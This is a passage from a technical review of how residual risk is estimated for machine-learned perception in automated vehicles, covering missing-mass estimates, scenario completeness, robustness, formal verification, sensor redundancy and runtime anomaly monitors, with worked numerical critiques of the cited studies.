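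A car that meets a carnival procession encounters dozens of strange costumes and vehicles within a minute. Counting each as a separate discovery would greatly overstate the chance of a surprise on the next trip, so it is better to count the procession once.

Guided searches cause the opposite error. When a tool learns from its earlier results, its chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, but the estimate also averages in the early period when the tool was searching less effectively (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2021). *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarises their finding as showing that existing methods significantly underestimate residual risk. Even a corrected estimate would describe only the chance that the search finds something new, not the chance that a car meets something new on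 the road.

### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to machine learning, where a model may handle a state badly if its data contain very few examples of it or none. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states that occur fewer than *m* times in the data, which equals the missing mass when *m* = 1.

Pal and colleagues used three datasets, none of them from vehicles or cameras. The first contains 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and falling. The second, a public benchmark, supplied 1,533 recordings of two people. The third contains 275 hospital admissions, which they grouped by main diagnosis.

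They found that the blind-spot mass grows as the description of a state becomes more detailed. In the public benchmark, adding sensor tilt split 14 activities into 44 states, and also adding movement intensity raised the number to 78. When they divided the wrist recordings very finely, 94.9% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure for the hospital data was also 94.9%.

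The agreement is weaker evidence that the problem is general than Pal and colleagues take it to be, because the figure depends on how finely they divided the data. If they had grouped the wrist recordings only by activity, the figure would have been below 3%, because there would have been only 12 groups, averaging 140 recordings each, and few recordings could have fallen into groups of fewer than five. In the hospital data, the figure means that about 261 of the 275 admissions fell into diagnosis groups of fewer than five, which is unsurprising in so small a sample.

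Pal and colleagues set the probability of each state equal to its share of the sample. A state that never occurred therefore gets a probability of zero, and the calculated missing mass is always zero. So these results are not Good–Turing estimates either, despite the paper's title. The 94.9% describes how thinly the data cover the states that did occur.

They also derive what they call a ceiling on accuracy. It expresses overall accuracy as the average of the accuracy in well-covered states and in blind ones, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is correct, but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly in blind states. A model that generalises well from similar states can be accurate there with few examples. Engineers would have to measure the model's accuracy in blind states, which is difficult because they have so few examples to test with.

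The definition is still useful for perception. A developer could find the combinations of weather, light and object type that have fewer than, say, 50 training images, calculate what share of driving each accounts for, and collect more images of the most common ones.

### Is the list of scenarios complete?

Hauer and colleagues ask how many recorded scenarios engineers need before they can stop looking for new types. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets a collector must buy to own every picture in a series.

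Engineers sort recorded driving into types such as "lane change" and "cut-in" and calculate the frequency of each. They add one hypothetical unseen type, choose a frequency *p* for it, and reduce the other frequencies slightly so that the total is still one. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of scenarios that is enough to include every type in, for example, 99% of the repetitions.

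In one example with 45 highway types and *p* = 0.0001, the number of scenarios needed is 46,561. Engineers who had recorded 50,000 could stop, with 99% confidence that they hadn't missed a type with that frequency. For *p* = 0.00001 they would need 512,982 and would have to keep recording. Three of the paper's four sets of frequencies, including this one, are invented.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the answer is close to −ln(0.01)/*p*, or about 46,000 for *p* = 0.0001. The calculation is the same as for failure-free driving, with scenarios in place of kilometres.

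Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, repeated the method on real traffic that a drone had filmed over German highways. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenes into categories. They tried three numbers of categories and three values of *p*. With *p* = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the results were:

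| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The same 9,841 scenes are therefore more than enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. The number of scenes required depends on the frequency of the rarest category, and finer sorting produces rarer categories. A category with a single scene among the 9,841 would by itself require about 29,500 scenes, nearly the whole requirement for 128 categories. Roßberg and colleagues see their result as contradicting Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of categories makes no difference, but the two results are compatible because the requirement depends on the rarest category's frequency.

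Roßberg and colleagues also selected the scenes so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common. That helps the network learn, but the calculated frequencies don't match those on the road. Each scene records only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. Even a complete list of categories built from this data would not include low sun, smoke or a painted child, so it would give little information about triggering conditions for perception.

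*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) instead measures coverage with labels that experts define. Roßberg and colleagues object that predefined labels cannot reveal a scenario that no label describes.

A heavy tail can make the completeness test misleading even when the test's frequencies are right. After driving system B for 10 million km, testers can say with 99% confidence that they haven't missed any given condition that occurs more often than once per 2.2 million km. They are right, because all of system B's conditions are far rarer than that, but the system still fails about once per 100,000 km. The test limits only the frequency of any single missing condition, whereas the Good–Turing estimate covers all the missing conditions together.

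### What counts as the same condition?

The most serious weakness of the Good–Turing estimate is that someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Waymo's cars were involved in 24 incidents at closed freeway lanes in 2026. None of these counts as a condition seen once if "closed lane" is a single condition, but many might if every arrangement of signs, cones and trucks is a separate condition.

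A sensible rule is to group the failures that a single repair would fix. Suppose system B's 10,000 conditions fall into families, and repairing one member repairs the whole family. The failure rate after the 10-million-km test then depends on the size of the families:

| Conditions that one repair fixes | Average failure rate after the repairs, per km |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
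| 500 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

If engineers count by family, the estimate is correct in each row. But if they assume that each repair fixes 500 conditions when it fixes only one, their estimate will be about 150 times too low. Engineers can often see which conditions a repair to conventional code will fix, but they have to test a retrained network to find out, because it may handle one closed lane correctly and fail at another that looks much the same to a person.

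### Representative driving and working repairs

The estimate applies only to driving that resembles the test. Hauer and colleagues note that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. Suppose 5% of later driving is in the mountains, where the car fails once per 10,000 km. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per km, which testers could not detect from the flat-country data.

The estimate also holds only if the domain stays the same. If a new kind of vehicle causes one failure per 100 million km, it adds 10⁻⁸ per km to the failure rate. That is negligible for system B but about 20 times the calculated remaining rate for system A, so estimates go out of date fastest for very safe systems.

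Finally, *f*₁/*τ* leaves out any condition that engineers have seen and wrongly believe they have repaired. If two of system A's ten repairs don't work, the failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per km, more than 4,000 times the estimate. *The Fly Fix Fly Antipattern* (2019) argues that developers who rely on repairing whatever goes wrong in road tests must show that they diagnosed each cause correctly, which is particularly hard when the repair is retraining.

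Koopman cites Waymo's handling of school buses as a case where training on a known problem did not solve it. Koopman speculates that this is because some newer systems use a single network that learns everything from sensor input to driving, so engineers can't easily tell which training data would remove an unwanted behavior.

The count also gives equal weight to a brief wobble and a fatal crash. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by the harm it can cause, and testers can do the same with conditions seen once by adding up their severities instead of counting them. The estimate is still correct on average, but it rests on much less data because severe conditions are usually a small minority. If 1% of system B's conditions can kill, testers will on average see about one lethal condition exactly once in 10 million km. They have a 37% chance of seeing no such condition, and the estimated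 rate of fatal failures from unseen conditions is then zero, although the true rate is about one per 10 million km.

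## What does evidence about the model itself add?

Road tests yield too few severe failures to show how dangerous the unseen conditions are. Developers can also examine the learned model. Burton considers this necessary because both the operating domain and the model weaken black-box evidence. The model does so because it can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical.

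### Why a passed test reveals little about its neighbours

Testers can often generalise from a single test of conventional code. If a program brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres, and the code contains no other rule about distance, a test at 15 metres also covers 14 and 16. A trained network has no such rule that testers could read.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness brittleness. In one of its examples, pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey makes the network detect a person. Brittleness also appears in video, where a detector may find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed.

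Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose a network's score is a sum over a million pixel values, each multiplied by 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel changes by 0.01, up or down at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.01 because most of the changes cancel out. If every change pushes the score the same way, it shifts by 10, a thousand times as much. A network can therefore tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on a particular faint pattern. Real networks are not simple sums, but they often behave like one when the changes to the input are small.

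Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, add that two networks with equal test scores can have completely different weaknesses.

### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, into four categories:

- **Measured failure rate:** the share of representative tests that the system fails.
- **Properties of the model:** targeted measurements of weaknesses that could lead to failures.
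- **Operation-time measures:** components that detect or compensate for errors while the machine is running.
- **Design-time measures:** changes to the training data, the model or the operating domain when the other evidence is not convincing enough.

Developers go through the categories repeatedly until the argument holds or they have to restrict what the system may do. For each property *k* they choose a measurement *Eₖ* and a validation target *VTₖ*. The argument then has this form:

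(*E*₁ ≥ *VT*₁ and … and *Eₙ* ≥ *VTₙ*) ⇒ 1 − *λ* ≥ *AC*

Here *λ* is the system's failure rate and *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability of success. The arrow stands for an inductive step, not a proof. The conclusion can be false even when every measurement meets its target. Burton calls this gap a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible. To do so, they have to show that each property correlates with the failures that matter for safety and that their method measures it accurately.

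*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that the industry has not agreed which methods are sufficient. It cites one convincing safety argument, for a simple function with a simple learning method, where developers could establish the properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. Camera-based obstacle detection is not a simple function and does not use a simple learning method.

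### How errors are distributed

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's work on braking showed that a long run of missed frames can cause a crash that the same number of scattered misses would not. Developers need labelled sequences to tell the two apart, because a test on single images scores both the same.

Burton also distinguishes missed objects from false ones. Later software can often filter out a false object that appears briefly, but it has little information for recovering an object the detector missed. Developers may therefore accept more false objects to reduce misses.

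The distribution of errors is the model property with the best evidence linking it to system failures, although the braking check covered only one driving stack in one situation. Clusters of errors can also help engineers find an unlisted condition. If most misses come from the same few drives, engineers can look through the images for something those drives share. This works only if the labelled data already include the condition.

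### Performance by class

An average can hide a group of objects that the detector handles badly. Suppose a test set contains 9,950 people on foot and 50 wheelchair users. If a detector misses 1% of the people on foot and 20 of the wheelchair users, its overall recall (the share of real objects it finds) is 98.8%, but its recall for wheelchair users is 60%. A detector that found all 50 could still have a true miss rate of almost 6% for wheelchair users, so small groups need their own test sets.

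Errors within a class also differ in importance. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nearby objects usually matter more than distant ones, and that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Standard training and test measures often give these errors equal weight.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, looked for gaps in the test data for two models, one that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway track in images. They added noisy data, data with combinations of conditions missing from the original tests, and data that produced new patterns of activity inside the models. Measured performance fell for both models, so the original tests had not revealed some weaknesses. The new figures are not failure rates for real operation, because Sahu and Carlan deliberately looked for difficult data.

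A measure that checks combinations of labelled factors can reveal cases nobody had thought of, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, but it cannot reveal factors missing from the labels. Someone still has to judge whether each case is plausible and find or photograph it. Apollo's failure to detect the deer shows that weakness in one class can lead to a collision. But this was a single simulated case, and a lower score for a class does not in itself show how many more accidents to expect.

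### Robustness to small changes

Robustness tests start from an input the model handles correctly and look for the smallest change that makes it fail. They usually give a range for the size of that change. An attack that succeeds with a change of size *U* gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change smaller than *L* can succeed gives a lower bound. Developers can also apply natural disturbances such as sensor noise or simulated fog and record how quickly performance falls.

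These tests can reveal an unexpected sensitivity to a known factor, such as a particular pattern of raindrops. They are much less likely to reveal an unlisted object, because they stay close to images that developers already have.

Improving robustness can also make a model less accurate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, trained one image classifier normally and another on deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the second was more robust, but it misclassified 16.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 8.5% for the first. A safety argument that included only the gain in robustness would therefore be misleading.

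This evidence is only weakly linked to system failures. No vehicle reacted to the errors that Delecki and colleagues provoked with small changes to lidar data, and the slightly shifted boxes in Wang and colleagues' test rarely made the whole system fail. Even if a model is sensitive to small changes, the machine may still cope with most of the resulting errors.

### Calibration of confidence

A calibrated detector is right as often as its confidence implies, so about 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Abrecht and colleagues report that neural networks are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. The usual confidence value is also calculated as if every object belonged to one of the training classes, so an unfamiliar object can receive a high value for the wrong class.

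One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into confidence. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the first is 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers it to 88%. The correction brings confidence closer to the network's actual accuracy, but it doesn't remove any classification errors because the highest-scoring class stays the same.

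The main reason to measure calibration is that low confidence could warn of an unknown condition while the machine is running. But the warning is least reliable when the condition is new, as Patel and Jung found when they tested in rain. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is usually no confidence value for later software to check. Patel and Jung also measured only perception errors, so their result does not show how often poor calibration leads to dangerous behaviour.

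### Measures of the model's internals

Software testers commonly measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a tool that generates tests for neural networks and proposed a similar measure, neuron coverage. A neuron is a small calculation inside the network whose result passes to the next layer. A test covers a neuron if its result exceeds a threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test covers.

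Neuron coverage addressed a weakness of code coverage. A neural network runs the same few lines of code for every input, so a handful of tests covers nearly all of them. Neuron coverage varied much more in the DeepXplore experiments. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

But high coverage can be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports finding unusual behaviour even after coverage reached 100%. The contrast with DeepXplore probably comes partly from different networks and thresholds. If each neuron is active for half of all inputs, the chance that 25 random inputs all fail to activate a given neuron is about 1 in 34 million. The network's output, however, depends on combinations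 of neurons, and 1,000 neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing attack methods so that the generated tests also increased neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, made the inputs less natural and biased the outputs more strongly towards particular classes. This is strong evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests. It doesn't rule out using patterns of neuron activity to find gaps in a collection of real images, which is closer to what Sahu and Carlan did.

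Researchers have since proposed finer measures that account for whole layers and how often different levels of activity occur. The dispute continues, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of these newer measures. Burton is cautious about internal measures in general because they may not correspond to anything that causes errors. They can help engineers explain a failure, for instance with a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output, but they do not justify a figure for residual risk on their own.

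### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof about every input in a defined set. One basic method tracks the range of each value through the network. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₁ is 0.6, *x*₂ is 0.4, and each may vary by 0.05. The result must lie between 0.65 and 0.95, so it is positive for every permitted input. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, no permitted change can alter the classification.

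This method ignores the connections between values, so the ranges usually become wider than necessary, and a failed proof doesn't mean that the network is wrong. More exact methods avoid this but need much more computation, and Dong and colleagues say that the size of the network and its inputs is the main limit on these methods. They also note that a verifier can normally prove only small regions safe.

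Faster verifiers can extend proofs to larger networks and larger changes to the input, but in 2026 a proof still covers only inputs that someone has described mathematically. Engineers can describe "this image with every pixel up to 2% brighter or darker", but they have no formula for every image that contains a pedestrian. A proof can therefore rule out failures close to a known image, including ones that sampling would miss. It can rule out failures in smoke only if the defined set includes realistic images of smoke.

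The result also applies only to the network. To extend it to the vehicle, engineers need a model of how the scene produces images and how the vehicle moves, and the extended proof holds only as far as that model is accurate.

### From local robustness to a failure rate

Dong and colleagues combine robustness with the frequency of different inputs. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two quantities for each cell *i*: the probability *Opᵢ* that an input in operation falls into it, and the share *λᵢ* of inputs in it that the model gets wrong. The overall probability of an error is:

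*λ* = Σ *Opᵢ* × *λᵢ*

To estimate *λᵢ*, they test many random points in the cell. If a model classifies a recorded image correctly but fails on 30 of 1,000 slight variations, an ordinary test records a pass, whereas this method assigns the cell an error rate of 3%. It therefore addresses the problem that passing a test on one input reveals little about nearby inputs. If engineers can prove that the model is correct on only part of a cell, they can conservatively assume that it fails on the rest.

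The first example is artificial. Each input is a point on a square and belongs to one of two classes, and the square has 62,500 cells. The results were:

| Measure | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.8% |
| Average over all cells, with equal weights | 0.30% |
| Average weighted by frequency | 0.49% |

The weighted figure is higher than the unweighted one because most errors occur near the border between the two classes, where inputs are also common. The gap between the weighted figure of 0.49% and the ordinary test error of 1.8% is more worrying, because both estimate the same quantity if the data represent real operation, as the method assumes. The reported upper bound on the weighted figure also rounds to 0.49%, so it excludes the test error.

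A small test set could explain part of the gap, but the method is also biased towards low estimates. Many cells contain no data, so their correct class is unknown. For these cells, Dong and colleagues use the model to classify random points and take the majority class as correct. A cell where the model is always wrong then counts as having no errors. Such cells matter most for unknown triggering conditions, but the method depends on the explicit assumption that the model does better than random guessing in every cell.

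With images, there are far too many cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate frequencies in this smaller space, and test the regions around randomly selected recorded images. On the small photographs, each region took 6.7 seconds. The calculation no longer includes regions without a recorded image, so an unrecorded condition adds nothing to *λ*, just as it adds nothing to an importance-sampling estimate.

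### Discounting a good test result

A measured recall can be too optimistic if the labels are wrong or the test images do not represent real driving. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, account for such doubts with subjective logic, a calculus that keeps a lack of knowledge separate from evidence of failure. For *r* successes and *s* failures, it assigns:

- belief *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
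- disbelief *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The weights for success (*b*), failure (*d*) and "don't know" (*u*) add up to 1, and the estimated success rate is *b* + *u*/2. If engineers trust the evidence to degree *t*, they multiply *b* and *d* by *t* and add the weight removed to *u*. The less they trust a test, the more weight moves from both success and failure to "don't know".

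Herd and Burton applied this to a network that found 470 of 480 images of construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small sample gave a lower bound of 95.6%, and a discount for imperfect calibration reduced it to 94%. The bound fell to 91% when they assumed 99% coverage of the operating domain, and to 70% when they assumed 90%. They call these 95% intervals, but their formulas give these bounds at 99%. The discount for calibration is questionable, since any sign that the network missed is already among the ten failures.

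The method has a larger effect on bigger test sets. Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests and needs a recall of at least 98%. The engineers put their belief in the labels at 0.995 and their belief that the tests represent real driving at 0.99. At 95% confidence, the results are:

| Evidence considered | Belief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
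| Test result alone | 0.99495 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| With doubt about the labels | 0.98998 | 0.00505 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| With doubt about representativeness as well | 0.98008 | 0.01500 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The estimate still meets the requirement after both discounts, but the lower bound does not. The remaining uncertainty is the same as after about 131 perfectly trustworthy tests. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 132 trustworthy ones. The engineers would do better to check the labels or collect images from conditions that the test set lacks.

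The exact bounds are less trustworthy than this general lesson. The number 2 in the formulas is a convention that sets how much evidence is needed to reduce uncertainty. A higher value is meant to require more evidence, yet replacing 2 with 20 would raise the final lower bound to 98.1%, and the detector would pass. Herd and Burton concede that researchers still have to check how well these distributions match the actual statistical uncertainty.

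*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses the same logic to judge whether a model meets a numerical safety requirement. In any such calculation, unknown triggering conditions affect the result mainly through the belief that the data are representative. Engineers can estimate label errors by checking a sample of labels, but they have no comparable sample of the conditions missing from their data. If they lowered their belief in representativeness from 0.99 to 0.95 in the pedestrian example, the same test results would give an estimated recall of 96.8%, down from the earlier estimate, and the lower bound would fall to 89%.

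## How much risk do redundancy, monitoring and restrictions remove?

Developers can build a machine that copes with some of the conditions missing from their data. If smoke hides a pedestrian from the camera but the radar still detects the person, the car can brake even if nobody listed smoke as a triggering condition. A software check that flags unfamiliar images can also help, as can a speed limit that leaves more time to stop. These measures can work against a condition nobody has identified, provided that it does not disable them too, which is hard to show when the condition is unknown.

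### Diagnostic coverage

Burton calls these operation-time measures, one of the four categories of evidence described earlier, and judges them by their diagnostic coverage. This is the share of dangerous errors of a given class that a measure detects or compensates for. Let *OTₖ* be the measured coverage for error class *k*, and *DCₖ* the coverage that the safety argument needs. Both join the measurements of the model in the earlier formula:

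(*E*₁ ≥ *VT*₁ and *OT*₁ ≥ *DC*₁ and … and *Eₙ* ≥ *VTₙ* and *OTₙ* ≥ *DCₙ*) ⇒ 1 − *λ* ≥ *AC*

High coverage lets developers accept a weaker model. If a detector makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km and the runtime measures handle 90% of these errors, one gets through every 100,000 km. The measures have to act in time, so an alarm just before impact should not count as handling the error.

Runtime measures cover some classes of error better than others. In Burton's example of a pedestrian detector, plausibility checks can remove false detections, and comparison with other sensors can reveal some missed pedestrians. Burton lists no runtime measure for objects that the model puts in the wrong class, so the model itself has to classify them accurately enough.

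The measures can also catch a different share of errors under unknown conditions than under known ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 dangerous errors come from conditions the developers know and ten from conditions they don't. In tests on the known conditions, the measures catch 99% of errors, so the developers expect one error in 100 to get through. If the measures catch only half of the errors from unknown conditions, about six in 100 get through, five of them from untested conditions.

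### Voting between three sensors

A redundant system does the same job in more than one way. One common design has three channels, such as a camera, a lidar and a radar with separate software, and brakes if at least two of them detect an obstacle. A single faulty channel can then neither prevent braking nor cause it. If each channel misses an obstacle with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability:

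P(vote fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the car has to react), the vote fails about 3 times in a million demands. A single channel fails more than 300 times as often.

Suppose that one demand in 10,000 defeats all three channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The vote then fails about once in 10,000 demands, more than 30 times as often as the formula predicts. Tests of the separate channels would hardly show the difference, because each still fails about once in 1,000 demands.

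Testers could look for common causes of failure by testing all three channels together. But to show with 95% confidence that the vote fails fewer than 3 times in a million demands, they would need a million demands without a failure. Redundancy was supposed to make this black-box test unnecessary, so developers need some other reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

### BMW's framework

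BMW relied on redundancy for Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method used to develop the system and get it approved in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, using simplified examples with illustrative numbers. They measure the uncertainty of each component and calculate its effect on the whole vehicle, to avoid the very long road tests that a black-box argument requires.

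In Werling and colleagues' introductory example, three sensors are tested on 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two. Since a sensor with no misses may still fail later, they estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the voting system as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. They conclude that the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

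That saving depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently, and the three counts are not enough to confirm that they do. Suppose the second sensor's only miss involved the same pedestrian as one of the third sensor's misses. The vote would then have failed once in 1,000 encounters, and the same formula would give 2/1,002, about 180 times the original estimate. Even if no misses coincided, a shared cause of misses that occurs once in 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000.

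Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this "first analysis". Their full method uses a Bayesian network, like the one Adee and colleagues drew for lidar, to model how conditions affect several parts of the car at once. In one example, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. The distance at which each channel detects it depends on the car's speed and the other vehicle's position and angle, and also varies at random. A simulation draws a value for each quantity, starts braking once two channels have detected the vehicle, and calculates the collision speed and the risk of injury.

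After 100,000 draws, the estimated risk of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 per 100,000 encounters. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours, more than seven times the example's rate for human drivers, so the hypothetical developers had to change their three-sensor design. This method is more useful than the simple voting formula, which would have made the same design look very safe.

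### Fog, glare and shared training data

Glare that blinds only the camera is consistent with the independence assumption. The vote then fails only if the lidar or the radar also misses the obstacle, which happens about twice in 1,000 demands if each of those two fails once in 1,000. If the sun also adds noise to the lidar, the camera and lidar failures are no longer independent.

Fog is a harder case because it can weaken the camera and the lidar together. The vote then fails even if the radar detects the obstacle. Engineers could let the radar trigger the brakes alone, but every false radar detection would cause an emergency stop. In BMW's example, the car monitors for extreme weather and hands control to the driver. The argument for sensor independence therefore depends partly on keeping the car out of such weather.

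Werling and colleagues name further common causes. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Engineers can account for a known common cause by measuring each channel under that condition, for instance with stationary objects only. But Werling and colleagues start their search for influences with a list from experts, so the network and the estimated risk leave out any common cause that nobody lists.

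Training data can also be a common cause of failure. If no channel's training data include an overturned lorry, all three may miss one. Werling and colleagues train the channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, but these datasets can still have the same gaps.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether separately trained networks fail independently. On their most lenient assumptions, a direct test of a perception system would take 15 billion km without a fatal accident. If two subsystems failed independently, testing each for about 260,000 km would be enough.

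Their networks, which classified small images, did not fail independently. Even the most diverse ones, with different training data and architectures, had a correlation between their errors of about 0.60. If two networks have the same failure probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and no correlation, both networks fail once in a million demands. A correlation of 0.001 would double that rate. With a correlation of 0.60, both fail about 600 times in a million, so the second network prevents only 40% of the first one's failures.

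The figure of 0.60 comes from simple tasks and does not apply directly to a camera and a radar on a car. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the correlation fell further, but not enough to achieve the promised saving. They could also train the networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require an analysis of independence before developers set a separate test target for each channel.

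### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and reacts when something looks untrustworthy. Out-of-distribution detection compares new inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement between networks that Patel and Jung used, measure the uncertainty in the model's output. Plausibility checks test the output against simple rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the data flow, and the model's speed and outputs.

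A monitor can also cause failures by rejecting a real person, as in ISO's skateboard example. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that Swedish researchers built for a simulator, had a similar problem on a larger scale. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains a complete safety case for the brake's learned component.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the detection into 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds content less accurately when that content is unlike the images it was trained on. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

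Borg and colleagues tested the detector and the monitor on images of simulated people and objects that had played no part in development. Within 80 metres, the results were:

| | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor removed 93% of the false detections, but it added nine missed pedestrians for each false detection it removed. About 92% of these added misses involved one simulated person, a male road worker, probably because of his work clothes. The training images contained only two men and a woman in casual or business dress. In an earlier internal test with other simulated people, the monitor had added only 20 misses in total.

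SMIRK still met its own requirement, which allowed misses in up to 7% of images within 50 metres. But it responds to an anomaly by not braking, which is unsuitable for unknown conditions. This prevents unnecessary stops for unfamiliar objects, but it also leaves any person who looks unfamiliar unprotected. If SMIRK slowed down instead, the same false alarms would delay the car without endangering the road worker.

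SMIRK's monitor can only check objects that the detector has found. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tackle the harder problem of objects that a lidar detector misses. Their monitor reads the detector's internal activity over four frames, or 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether it is currently missing a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames of real driving, of which about 15% contained a miss. The last column follows from their figures:

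| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Frames without a miss that raised an alarm | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the misses, the monitor has to raise an alarm in nearly four out of five frames. A car that slowed down at every alarm would rarely reach normal speed. Using four frames instead of one only reduced the false alarms at that 95% catch rate from 81.8% to 75.9%.

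The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at flagging frames with missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one usually has a high confidence value. They present their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. The figures are not diagnostic coverage in Burton's sense, because many of the misses would not have made a car do anything dangerous.

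### Why coverage of unknown anomalies stays unknown

Developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate fairly well because they have plenty of normal data. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) detects when predictions of other vehicles' paths become unreliable. It estimates the usual size of the prediction errors from familiar driving and looks for a lasting change. But its guarantees for unfamiliar driving assume that the change belongs to a defined family, and developers have no data from unknown conditions to check this assumption.

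They therefore test monitors on anomalies that they already have, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four networks to classify small photographs and tested three monitors on unfamiliar images. These are the false-alarm rates at which one monitor, ODIN, caught 95% of the unfamiliar images:

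| Unfamiliar images | Network VGG16 | Network WRN-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other things | 61% | 48% |
| House numbers | 45% | 42% |
| Random noise | 99.8% | 0.5% |

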